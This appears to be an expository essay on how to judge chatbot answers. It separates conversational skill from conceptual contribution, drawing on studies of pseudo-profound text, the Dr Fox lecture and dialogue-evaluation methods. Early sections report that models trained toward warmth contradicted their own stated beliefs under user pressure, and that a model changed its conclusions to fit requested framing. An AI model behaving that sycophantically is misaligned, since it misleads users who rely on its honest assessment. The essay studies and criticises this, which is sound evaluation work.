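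Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth can do harm. They made two training sets from the same questions, one with a warm tone throughout and the other with a tone matched to the subject, for example direct for mathematics and firm with users who might want agreement. They then tested whether the trained models contradicted their own stated beliefs under pressure. All three models did worse when trained on the uniformly warm set, scoring 0.27 against 0.42, 0.22 against 0.51, and 0.55 against 0.62. However, firm replies probably disagree more often than warm ones, so the two sets may have differed in agreement as well as tone.

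Asking for warmth in a prompt is a different intervention because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Shi and colleagues also tried eight prompts on two models. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.915 to 0.846 as the prompts became warmer. Llama's score rose from 0.390 to 0.646 under a different prompt, modelled on the one Ibrahim and colleagues had used. Shi and colleagues think the prompt's detailed instructions helped Llama to reason. The starting prompt had asked for direct answers, so Llama may have been answering without working through the problems, and the gain may have little to do with warmth. The same warm prompt halved Llama's score on medical reasoning, from 0.434 to 0.217.

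These results show that the effect of a warm prompt depends on the model and the task, but they can't refute a finding about fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested prompts and found smaller, less consistent losses than with fine-tuning.

Acknowledging a user's emotions can make an answer worse even when the model doesn't agree with anything false. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of emotion to medical questions, the accuracy of the untrained Llama model fell from 0.43 to 0.29. The model sometimes sent the user to a crisis service instead of answering. A judge might reasonably find such a reply caring, but it contributes nothing to the medical question.

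### Recording changed claims and changed tone separately

A judge who records only that an answer has become "more sycophantic" doesn't show whether its tone or its claims changed. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, recorded the two separately. They gave a language model four summaries of study results and asked for a report on each. The first summary described a real effect. The second described an apparent effect that response length explained (a confound). The third described no effect in a study large enough to find one, and the fourth described a study too small to settle anything.

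Each summary came with one of four instructions, which asked for a neutral report, an honest one, the strongest case for the findings, or the harshest criticism of them. The model answered each of the 16 combinations 30 times, giving 480 reports. An LLM judge compared every report with the correct interpretation and separately flagged changes in conclusion and tone. Each cell below gives the share with a changed conclusion, then the share with a changed tone.

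| Results | Neutral | Honest | Strongest case | Harshest criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10% | 3%, 47% | 97%, 100% |
| Confound | 0%, 7% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 13% | 0%, 83% |
| No effect, large study | 0%, 0% | 0%, 7% | 0%, 90% | 7%, 100% |
| Study too small | 3%, 3% | 13%, 7% | 100%, 97% | 70%, 100% |

The confound case shows why it is useful to flag changes in tone and conclusion separately. Harsh instructions changed the report's tone 83% of the time but never changed its conclusion. When the effect was real, the same instructions changed the conclusion almost every time, because the model generated doubts about a sound result. A single sycophancy score would understate this difference.

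The model's conclusions didn't always shift toward what the user wanted. When the user asked for the strongest case from the small study, the model usually didn't claim an effect. Its mistake was to state too confidently that there was none.

Balani and Panda say that two cells contain nearly all the changed conclusions, but their own percentages imply that those cells contain 59 of the 88. Another 21 come from harsh criticism of the small study.

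Anyone copying the method should fix a flaw in the tone flag. The flag is defined as "tone only", meaning that the conclusion is still correct, but the judge often set both flags on the same report. With the real effect and harsh instructions, at least 29 of the 30 reports got both. It would be simpler to ask separately whether the conclusion changed and whether the tone changed, and to count a report as "tone only" when only the tone did.

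The judge should also record whether the tone became more positive or more negative. It separately flagged only 5 of 480 reports for making results sound better than they were, yet it found a changed tone in about 74 of the reports meant to make the strongest case. Either the tone in those reports seldom became more positive, or the judge applied the flags inconsistently.

The published results don't show which, because Balani and Panda report no comparison between the judge and human readers. They also don't name the judge or the model that wrote the reports. The 480 reports come from only 16 prompts, so the very small p-values show that the model reacted consistently to those prompts but can't show that other data would produce the same pattern.

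Their judge could consult the correct interpretation. On the copy question, a judge can instead compare an edited answer with its original and check whether its claim about survival has changed. Of the three sentences added to the plain deep answer, only "You're right that you would survive" should be marked as changing that claim.

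## How a philosophical voice can pass for depth

The adorned shallow answer to the copy question sounds like philosophy. It dwells on the "small, mysterious word 'you'", contrasts one sense of survival with another, and ends by accepting that the question may stay open. Philosophers do these things while working through a problem, so a reader may take the style as a sign that the answer contains the same kind of reasoning.

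### Features of the voice

Each feature below can contribute something to an answer to the copy question. The right-hand column shows the same feature contributing nothing. The examples of paradox, grand framing, announced nuance and displayed humility come from the adorned shallow answer, with the paradox slightly shortened. The other three examples would fit easily in that answer.

| Feature | Work it can do | Without the work |
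|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns | "Continuity" and "identity" name two relations that the case of two copies pulls apart. | "Identity is a continuity of becoming." |
| Paradox | A contradiction (one person who is also two) gives a reason to reject an assumption. | "In one sense you would survive, yet in another sense you would not." |
| Grand framing | It shows what else depends on the answer, such as whether you have reason to fear the machine. | "It touches something most of us carry quietly through our lives." |
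| Named thinkers | Parfit's name leads the reader to a particular argument about a halved brain. | "Thinkers from Locke to Parfit have wrestled with this." |
| Rhetorical questions | "Why would killing you make the copy you?" asks the reader to defend a claim. | "Who, in the end, is the 'you' that asks?" |
| Announced nuance | It separates two meanings and says what follows from each. | "Perhaps it depends on what we mean by that small, mysterious word 'you'." |
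| Displayed humility | It says where the argument could fail, for example if two people shared the body all along. | "Maybe learning to live beside such a question is part of the journey." |

The shallow answer distinguishes two senses of "survive", and an answer could build on that distinction. But it gives no reason why one sense should matter more than the other.

A philosophical voice doesn't show that an answer is shallow, either. The adorned deep answer opens with the same two sentences, then gives a real argument.

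### Why readers supply the depth themselves

Readers who can't follow an argument, or don't have time to, have to rely on cues such as who wrote it and whether it sounds expert. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber observes that readers all too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He attributes this to how people trust and interpret each other.

If you can't find a plain meaning in a passage by an author you trust, you could conclude that the author wrote badly or that the meaning is too deep for you to see yet. Your trust inclines you towards the second conclusion, so you keep looking until you find a meaning, and then credit the author with it. Sperber argues that this overappreciation can escalate across a whole population, presumably because each admirer gives the next reader another reason to trust the author.

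Two readers may both find "Identity is a continuity of becoming" insightful, even though they do the thinking themselves and reach opposite answers. One takes it to mean that you are your chain of memories, in which case a copy of you might be you. The other takes it to mean that you are a living body that changes gradually, in which case the copy is not you.

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Those mechanisms can do little with a vague sentence, because it makes no definite claim for readers to compare with what they already know.

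### Meaningless sentences and irrelevant neuroscience

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, asked people to rate how profound they found sentences that had no intended meaning. Two websites generated sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" by randomly combining vague buzzwords in a grammatical structure. In the first study, 279 students at a Canadian university rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3.

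People did notice some difference between these sentences and others. In the third study, mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44. The random sentences, mixed with vague tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra, averaged 2.72, and motivational quotations averaged 3.05. The gap below quotations was wider in the fourth study, where random sentences averaged 2.29 and quotations averaged 3.13.

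A high rating for a random sentence might mean that the person can't tell sense from nonsense, or that they call nearly everything profound. To separate the two, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for the random sentences from their average for the quotations. People who did better on a set of reasoning problems had a somewhat larger gap in the third study (a correlation of 0.23), but in the fourth the correlation was only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance. The tendency to call nearly everything profound clearly played some part, since 22 of the 114 people in the third study found even the mundane statements somewhat profound.

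The study's design may make people look more gullible than they are. Participants were told to think about what each sentence might mean, which encouraged them to find a meaning, and four of the five rating options described the sentence as at least somewhat profound. The comparison also assumes that quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" are deep. Finally, participants saw each sentence without a surrounding argument, whereas a reader of a chatbot's answer can check whether a grand sentence connects to the rest.

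Irrelevant science can impress people too. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others merely restated the finding. Each appeared with or without a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to its logic. People with no training and students taking a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the remark, but experts did not.

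Critics pointed out that the remark also made the explanations longer. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) partly answered this objection. Across four experiments with 385 students, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings more than irrelevant social science did, so length probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Adding brain images made no further difference. The shallow answer could gain the same appeal by mentioning that the hippocampus helps to form the memories the copy would inherit, which is true but gives no reason to think that the copy would or wouldn't be you.

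### The Dr Fox lecture

In the best-known experiment on empty eloquence, in 1970, an actor gave a lecture on a course for university teachers in the health professions. The organisers introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke for an hour on game theory in the education of physicians and took questions for another half hour. According to the magazine Significance, the talk borrowed phrases from a *Scientific American* article on game theory, but not their meaning. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the research, adds that the talk's writers filled it with ambiguities, invented terms and contradictions.

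The audience rated Dr Fox's lecture very favourably, as did two later groups who watched a film of it. *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that nine people even said they had read his publications. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, concluded that the lecture had seduced its listeners into thinking they had learned something. But they had no second lecture for comparison and did not test learning. Their questionnaire asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and a listener could say yes to that without being fooled.

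Ware and Williams ran better experiments a few years later. They had the same actor give six versions of a medical lecture, covering many, some or few of the relevant points with either high or low enthusiasm. Irrelevant details and anecdotes replaced the missing points. When the delivery was enthusiastic, students rated the lecture equally well however much it covered, but they scored lower on a test when it covered less. They did learn more from the enthusiastic lectures than from the dull ones. A 1982 meta-analysis of 12 such studies found that enthusiasm strongly affected ratings and had much less effect on learning, while content did the reverse.

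Researchers disagreed about whether more detailed rating forms would help. Strømsø describes a 1979 study by Meier and Feldhusen in which enthusiasm raised the ratings on every dimension of the form, including those unrelated to it, which looks like a halo effect. Content raised only the rating for explaining things well. But when Marsh and Ware reanalysed the earlier experiments in 1982, they found that the single total had combined at least five different factors. Once they separated these, enthusiasm affected only the rating for enthusiasm, and content affected the rating for the lecturer's knowledge. The pattern also depended on motivation, as only content mattered among students who expected a reward for correct test answers.

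Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. The ratings stayed favourable when the researchers reversed the wording of the questions, warned students against agreeing automatically, or left out the impressive introduction. Students who had studied game theory said the content was meaningless but found Dr Fox engaging and entertaining.

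The result changed when Peer and Babad asked the students directly whether they had learned anything. Most said no, and the paper's title declares educational seduction "ruled out". That is too strong, since about 30% of the students did think they had learned something, as Strømsø notes. But the experiment shows that many people who praise a performance can also report, when asked, that it taught them nothing.

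In *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the mathematics lecturer Gordon Knight (1977) writes that teaching involves relationships among a teacher, some content and a student, and that student ratings focus on the one between teacher and student. The ratings tend to miss how well the teacher handles the content and how much of it the student learns. A single rating of a chatbot's answer can miss the same things.

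### Language models as judges of profundity

Early language models rated empty sentences as more profound than people did. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave GPT-4 and five smaller models the instructions and sentences from the 2015 experiments. GPT-4's average profoundness rating for the 30 random sentences and Chopra tweets was 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people.

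The researchers treat any rating below 3 as "not profound" and conclude that people saw through the sentences. But 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound", and Pennycook and colleagues had taken an almost identical average as a sign that people largely failed to see through them. The difference between GPT-4's ratings and people's is clearer than whether either saw through the sentences.

GPT-4 also overrated mundane and motivational statements by about as much, so its ratings were too high in general. A correction that lowered all its scores might have fixed most of the error. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the pseudo-profound sentences, which suggests that the style itself raised their ratings. The version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback gave higher ratings than the version without that training. That would fit the idea that human feedback makes models more credulous, but the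 comparison covers only one model family.

When the prompt included one or three example sentences with suitable ratings, GPT-4's scores for the empty sentences fell to about the human level, while its scores for the other statements did not change significantly. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning made no clear difference. The researchers say they let the models produce only a single token (a word or part of a word) as the rating. If this limit also applied to the reasoning prompts, GPT-4 could not write out any steps, which may explain the result.

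These models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how current judges would perform. Ji and colleagues ran a more recent test with persuasively presented research ideas, and the judges varied widely.

### Being mistaken for Dennett

Another way to test a philosophical answer is to see whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten questions, then showed readers Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%.

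On one question, 11 experts chose a machine answer containing the phrase "huge and complex question", and only 8 chose Dennett's own. The phrase is a good example of announced nuance, though the vote doesn't show that it persuaded them. Another machine answer used the grand phrase "unmeasured forces". Experts gave it 1.20 out of 5 for sounding like Dennett, while readers without a philosophical background gave it 3.59 for sounding like a philosopher. Because the two groups were answering different questions, the gap doesn't show that the lay readers thought the answer was good. An expert could also have given it a low score just for contradicting Dennett's known views.

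The study asked readers to identify an author, which is possible without following any reasoning. The survey *From Text to Discovery* (2026) nevertheless interprets the study as showing that language models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialists. A model could sound like Dennett by repeating a position he had already published, which would add nothing for a reader who knew it. It could also fail the test by producing a strong new objection to Dennett, because he would never have written it. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser themselves describe the task as only an indirect measure of quality. It provides some information, since an expert would probably recognize an answer full of obvious blunders as the model's, but scoring contribution requires someone to examine what the answer argues.

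### Questions to ask of a passage

A rater can check a grand passage by asking four questions about it. The table shows them applied to one sentence from the adorned deep answer and one from the adorned shallow answer.

| Question | "They cannot both be you, because two people are not one person." | "Maybe learning to live beside such a question is part of the journey." |
|---|---|---|
| What does it claim, in one plain sentence? | You can't be the same person as two different people. | You may have to accept not knowing. |
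| What does it rule out? | With the case of two copies, it rules out that continuing your psychology is enough to be you. | Nothing about whether you would survive |
| Which objection does it answer? | "The copy has all my memories, so it must be me." | None |
| What do you lose by deleting it? | The reason for the answer's conclusion | Perhaps some comfort, but no step in the reasoning |

The plain-sentence test can fail if the rater is too generous. A clever rater can read a good claim into "Identity is a continuity of becoming", just as a trusting reader can. One remedy is to have two raters restate the passage separately. If one writes that you are your memories and the other that you are your body, the raters supplied the meaning themselves. A single rater can instead point to the words that support the restatement, and give no credit for a claim the answer doesn't make.

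The deletion test can be too strict. If a rater deletes the question that closes the deep answers, the argument about two copies remains intact, but the reader loses the distinction between identity and what matters in survival, so the question deserves credit for contribution. A different problem arises when an answer makes its argument twice, because the rater could delete either version and lose nothing. The rater should then delete both to see what the argument contributes.

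### Dismissing a real argument as empty

A judge who learns to distrust the philosophical voice may also reject sound arguments. Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested one model, Tk-Instruct, that gave low ratings to both the empty sentences and the motivational quotations. On a test of only empty sentences, it would have looked like the most discerning judge. A fair test therefore has to include difficult passages that contain real arguments.

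People may also reject a passage because of its style. In the second study by Pennycook and colleagues, people who knew of Deepak Chopra gave the random sentences an average of 2.3, and everyone else gave them 2.6. Chopra had written none of them, though one of the websites drew its vocabulary from his tweets. People who knew of him may have recognised the style and marked the sentences down for it. These sentences deserved low ratings, but the same habit would lead people to mark down a good argument in similar language. The later studies found no reliable difference between the two groups.

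How hard a reader is willing to work also matters. In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that we can't understand how reviewers judge papers without understanding what makes them more or less charitable. A reviewer who expects sense will work harder at a dense paragraph than one who expects nonsense. Following a difficult argument takes some charity, but the rater should use it to work out what the words say, without adding premises the author left out.

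Suppose a logician answers the copy question like this.

> Suppose psychological continuity is sufficient for identity. Then in the two-copy case, you are identical to both copies, so they must be identical to each other. But they are not, so psychological continuity is not sufficient for identity.

Most people who asked the question out of curiosity would find this note unhelpful, and some might suspect that the symbols were there to impress them. But it passes all four tests, because it states the deep answers' argument in symbols and removing any line would leave a gap. A rater who can't follow the symbols should report that they couldn't assess the argument and pass it to someone who can. The note might get a 1 for conversational competence, but it deserves nearly the same mark for contribution as the plain deep answer, which adds only the closing question about what matters in survival.

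## Scoring conversational competence

A curious adult who received the logician's note would probably give up at the phrase "sufficient for identity". The note contains a good argument but fails as a reply to that person. A scale for conversational competence should let a judge say exactly where it fails.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow four maxims. A speaker should give as much information as the moment needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have reason to believe (quality), stick to the point (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner).

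Three of Grice's four maxims carry over easily to a scale for chatbots. Relation becomes a criterion about addressing the question, manner one about being easy to follow, and quantity one about length. Quality concerns the substance of the answer, so it should affect the score for what the answer contributes. None of the four covers kindness, but *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) adds maxims of benevolence and transparency for conversations between people and AI.

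People also break the maxims on purpose. Suppose a friend answers the copy question with "Would you be happy for it to go home to your family?" The friend's point is that if you find the idea horrible, you may not really think the copy is you. A judge who looks only for literal relevance would mark the reply as off topic.

### From one rating to coded behaviours

The first large chatbot contests relied on general impressions. In the Alexa Prize, users rated a whole conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended (*The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, 2023). In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues instead asked raters whether each reply made sense in context (sensibleness) and, if so, whether it was specific to that context (specificity), with a yes or no answer to each question. Replying "That's nice" to "I love tennis" makes sense but isn't specific,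 because it would fit dozens of other remarks.

They added the second question because a vague reply can easily pass as sensible. To show this, they built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time. None of its replies were specific, whereas 39% of DialoGPT's were. A bot can score well on a scale with only one criterion by using a simple trick to meet it.

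Sensibleness still combined several criteria. Raters had to answer "no" if a reply was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, so a "no" didn't show which of these applied.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) defines 16 chatbot behaviours, such as ignoring what the user just said, contradicting an earlier turn, repeating information and misreading an emotion. For each reply by the chatbot, raters recorded which behaviours were present. A chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

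Counting events like these leaves less room for a general impression to affect the score than a mark from 1 to 5 does. A rater who likes an answer can easily give it a 4 for relevance instead of a 3 for that reason alone, because nothing in the answer marks the boundary between the two. A rater who is asked whether the reply ignored the person's last question has to look for something specific, and a colleague who disagrees can ask to see it. In a conversation with 15 replies, the rater also makes 15 separate decisions, so a good impression would have to bias many of them to change the result much.

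Finch and colleagues compared the methods on 400 conversations with four chatbots. Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the 1 to 5 marks or side-by-side choices. The behaviours were also better for telling some chatbots apart. The table shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots each measure could distinguish at the 5% significance level.

| What raters judged | Counted behaviour | Mark for each reply | Mark for the conversation | Side-by-side choice |
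|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 (contradicts itself) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | 2 (ignores the user) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

So counting helped a lot with consistency but not with relevance. Finch and colleagues also gave the raters who counted behaviours practice conversations with corrections. If the other raters had no such training, some of the extra agreement may come from the practice. Counting also took longer, with a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation for the final set of behaviours, against 2.8 minutes for marking the conversation as a whole.

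Another reason one score is not enough is that a high rating for a conversation can be very weak evidence of what the person learned from it. The users who had the conversations also rated their overall quality, and those ratings depended substantially on emotional understanding, relevance and consistency. How well the chatbot expressed knowledge predicted them poorly. These were casual chats with systems from 2021, so the balance may be different when someone asks a philosophical question.

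Language models could make the counting cheaper, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) tested them on nine of the behaviours, using 1,634 of the labelled replies. But models can be unreliable even on yes-or-no questions. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, whether replies to Reddit questions followed each of Grice's maxims. Two people checked its labels for 150 of the replies and judged 94% and 92% of the quality labels correct, but only 51% and 73% of the relation labels. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), a language model flagged almost all the maxims as violated, while people were more reluctant to flag any.

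Pawar and colleagues also warn that the maxims reflect Western norms. A judge who applies them strictly may penalize indirectness or elaboration that some communities consider polite. Criteria should therefore be based on what suits the person who asked, and the judge needs a short description of that person.

### Six criteria

The scale below has six criteria based on these ideas. Each anchor describes something a judge can point to in the answer. A judge who gives a 1 or a 3 should quote the words that led to the score or name what is missing.

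| Criterion | Low (1) | Middle (3) | High (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes up the question | Replies to a different question, or to none | Discusses the topic but never says what follows for the question | Replies to the question, or explains why it needs changing first |
| Easy to follow on first reading | This person would lose the thread | This person would have to reread a step or guess at a word | This person could say what it means after one reading |
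| Suits the person in tone | Something would jar or hurt | Nothing jars, but nothing is fitted to this person | The manner fits this person and their situation |
| Proportionate length | Most of it could go, or it is too short to use | Part of it could go, or one needed explanation is missing | Every sentence is worth this person's time |
| Keeps track of earlier turns | Contradicts or forgets something important | Repeats something settled, or misses a useful detail | Fits what came before, and explains any change of mind |
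| Gives a way to continue | Closes off the topic, or asks so much that the person can't tell where to start | Leaves an opening without pointing to it | Offers something specific to take up, or makes clear that the matter is finished |

The first and fifth criteria come closest to counting, because a judge can check them against the transcript. If the person said two turns ago that they don't believe in souls, and the answer relies on souls without comment, the judge can mark that down without knowing any philosophy.

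Reading ease and length need separate scores because a short answer can be hard to read. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) cites a user who found GPT-6 Astra's wording denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. This is one person's impression, but a word count would miss such a difference.

The last criterion is included because the person may want to continue the conversation after the answer. A stock "Let me know if you have any other questions!" gets no more than a 3, since it would fit any answer. Someone who asks for a train time doesn't need an invitation to explore further, so a reply that simply answers the question can get a 5.

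Here are the marks for the four copy answers, again assuming that the curious adult enjoys the adorned manner. There are no earlier turns to score, so the average covers only the other five criteria.

| Criterion | Plain deep | Adorned deep | Plain shallow | Adorned shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes up the question | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Easy to follow | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Suits in tone | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
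| Proportionate length | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Way to continue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The shallow answers score higher than the deep ones, as they should on this scale, because they say directly in what sense the person would or wouldn't survive. The deep answers open with a different case, a machine that spares the original, and never say what it implies for the case in the question. A beginner might also have to reread the step from two copies to the conclusion. Opening with "Having your memories wouldn't be enough to make the copy you" would help with both problems without changing the argument. The deep answers get a 5 because their closing question gives the person something definite to think about.

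A judge can now credit adornment only under tone, so it adds 0.4 of a point instead of the two points first supposed for these answers. For someone tired and in a hurry, the plain answers would get a 5 for tone and the adorned ones a 1. The adorned deep answer would also drop to 3 for length, and the adorned shallow one to 1, because more than half of its words could be cut. The plain deep answer would then average 4.2, the plain shallow one 4.6, and each adorned one 3.0.

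An average can hide a serious failure. A charming reply to the wrong question could get a 1 for addressing the question and a 5 on each of the other four marks, which average 4.2. So an answer that gets a 1 for addressing the question should get a 1 overall. A developer with good reasons could change the equal weights, but the separate marks should stay visible either way.

### Praise, politeness and empathy

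A judge's own taste can influence the tone score more than any other score. Wu and colleagues recommend coding empathy, politeness, praise and unsupported endorsement separately, so the judge has four smaller questions to answer before choosing a mark.

| What to look for | Example in a reply to the copy question | Effect on the tone mark |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Thank you for asking it." | Usually small |
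| Praise | "What a wonderful question." | Up if it suits the person, down if it grates |
| Empathy | "A question about your own survival can easily cost you some sleep." | Up if the person mentioned losing sleep, down if they are just curious |
| Unsupported endorsement | "You're right that you would survive." | None |

Endorsement has no effect here because it belongs with the answer's claims, which the judge scores separately.

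A phrase that suits one answer can become tiresome when repeated across many. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly connected to what the situation requires, so a judge can't identify one from a single answer. They propose two measures for a set of answers: the share that contain the phrase, and the share in which a judge finds at least one use of it unnecessary or inappropriate. If "What a wonderful question" appears in 60 of 100 answers and judges find it out of place in 45, the measures are 60% and 45%.

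The second figure matters more for quality, because some phrases are useful even when repeated. "In other words", for example, may help a reader every time. A judge may also have read the same opening a hundred times, while the person who asked may be seeing it for the first time. Recurrence should therefore go in a report on the chatbot, not in the mark for one answer. Wu and colleagues present all this as a protocol for future studies and haven't tested it on judges.

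### Adjusting for length

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies that chatbots gave to people with emotional problems. For each of five qualities, including empathetic understanding and naturalness, it had to choose a winner and grade the winner's advantage from one plus sign to five.

The same length rule applied to all five. A reply under 300 words kept its full advantage. A winning reply between 300 and 480 words lost one level of advantage, and a reply above 480 words had to be significantly better to win.

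The rule suits people in distress, who may not want to read 500 words, and makes it hard for a chatbot to win by padding. It is also better than a vague instruction to ignore length, because other researchers can see exactly what the judge was supposed to do.

But the rule makes the scores harder to interpret. If a long reply loses on naturalness, the verdict doesn't show whether it sounded stiff or was simply long. Length may even count twice, since the instructions for naturalness already call for a moderate amount of information, with no more than three suggestions or two questions. And because the rule penalizes long replies on all five qualities, the five scores will look more closely related than they are.

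The instructions also don't settle who wins when a reply with the smallest possible advantage loses a level, because that leaves the replies tied and the judge may not call a tie. The fixed limits ignore what the person asked for, so they would penalise a careful 400-word reply to someone who had asked for the whole argument. They would also miss the adornment that more than doubles the length of the shallow copy answer, because all four copy answers are under 120 words. A separate mark for proportionate length avoids these problems, and anyone who wants a combined score can still calculate one.

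Naturalness was hard to judge even with detailed instructions. Lv and colleagues compared candidate judges with psychological experts using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For naturalness, Gemini reached 0.57 and the six other candidates reached 0.33 to 0.43. Gemini reached between 0.66 and 0.77 for the other four qualities. The instructions favour a chatty manner, and one of their model replies begins "Oh my, that sounds exhausting!" Some people would like that and others would find it false, which is a good reason to ask whether the tone suits the person in the conversation rather than whether it sounds natural in general.

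The results also show why the scores should stay separate, since an average hides the differences between them. In English, GPT-5 ranked last of the nine chatbots for naturalness but second for helping people regulate their emotions. Its average score across the five qualities ranked eighth.

### Three borderline cases

Some features of an answer seem to belong to both scores. The judge should ask what such a feature does for each score, rather than split the credit between them.

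Clarity is the most common case. "Having your memories and character isn't enough to make someone you" is easier for a beginner to understand than "Psychological continuity is not sufficient for identity" and makes nearly the same claim, so the improvement counts only towards conversational competence. Replacing a vague claim with a precise one, however, changes what the answer contributes. To tell the difference, the judge can write down the claim before and after the change. If the claim is the same, only the conversational mark should change.

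A well-chosen example can help a reader picture a claim, support the claim, or do both. The adorned deep answer describes two people "each reaching for the same morning coffee". The coffee makes the scene vivid, but the argument works without it. The argument does need the two people, who make the problem easy to imagine and also give a reason to reject a claim. So the coffee can earn credit only for conversation, while the two people can earn credit for both conversation and what the answer contributes. This isn't double counting, because an example could do either job without the other.

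A clarifying question is the hardest case. Here are three that a chatbot might ask in reply to the copy question.

> Could you tell me more about what you mean?

> Do you want to know whether someone with your memories would wake up, or whether that person would be you?

> If the machine left you standing there, would you still think the copy was you?

The first question lets the person continue but adds nothing to their understanding. The second separates two things they may have been treating as one, and the third exposes the assumption that a perfect copy must be you. To decide whether such a question deserves credit for contribution, the judge can imagine that the person never replies. The second and third questions deserve credit because they would still leave the person with a distinction or a problem, while the first would leave them with nothing.

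To score conversational competence, the judge should ask whether the question is easy to answer and well timed. Lv and colleagues told their judge to prefer open questions to closed ones, which makes sense when someone is struggling to describe a feeling. The third question above is closed, but it works because a yes or no commits the person to a view they can then examine. Someone who wanted a quick answer might reasonably find it evasive, though, and its conversational score should then be lower, even though its contribution is the same.

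### What if people want style?

Someone might object that separating the scores treats style as a distraction. People reasonably want answers that are pleasant to read. They can't use an argument they can't follow, and a frightened person may need a kind reply before they can think about an argument. On this view, a judge who gives the embellished answer a higher mark is correctly recognizing a better answer.

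The objection is right that style has value, and a judge should record that value in the conversational score. A judge who finds the adorned shallow answer delightful, and believes the person would too, can give it a 5 for tone and say why, without also calling it deep. If a chatbot is meant to keep lonely people company, its developer may decide that the conversational score matters more than the other one. They could still see that the answer contains no argument, and that the curious adult might have been just as happy with one that did.

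## Scoring conceptual contribution

A score for conceptual contribution can rest on judgments that philosophers share even when they disagree about the conclusion. In the copy question, for example, nobody has established whether you would survive, so a judge can't score an answer by checking its conclusion. But philosophers on both sides can agree that the case of two copies is a serious problem for anyone who thinks having your memories is enough to make someone you.

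### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument both conclude that it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". The raters gave one critique full marks for strength and the other almost none, because only one correctly identifies which premise contains the "ought". A judge who scored only the conclusions would have to give both critiques the same score.

Cooper and colleagues built the dataset now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which contains these critiques, on the idea that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. They also think context makes an argument easier to evaluate. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob could object that our reactions to some cases, such as the trolley problem, seem to depend on more than consequences, or that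 the theory runs into trouble when amounts of well-being are infinite.

The first objection is more central, but it will always rely on intuition. Although the second is easier to establish conclusively, it hardly matters if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. A brief version of the first objection is also weak if she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive results. Bob's judge can work all this out without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

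Cooper and colleagues say this approach is hard to justify in theory. As evidence in its favor, they point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is encouraging, but people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how much it proves. The team's own ratings test the approach more directly.

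### What the raters scored

The version of LMCA in the paper has 951 critiques of 442 position texts, on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated some of them. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. A short text and its critique took a rater about 5 to 15 minutes.

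| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
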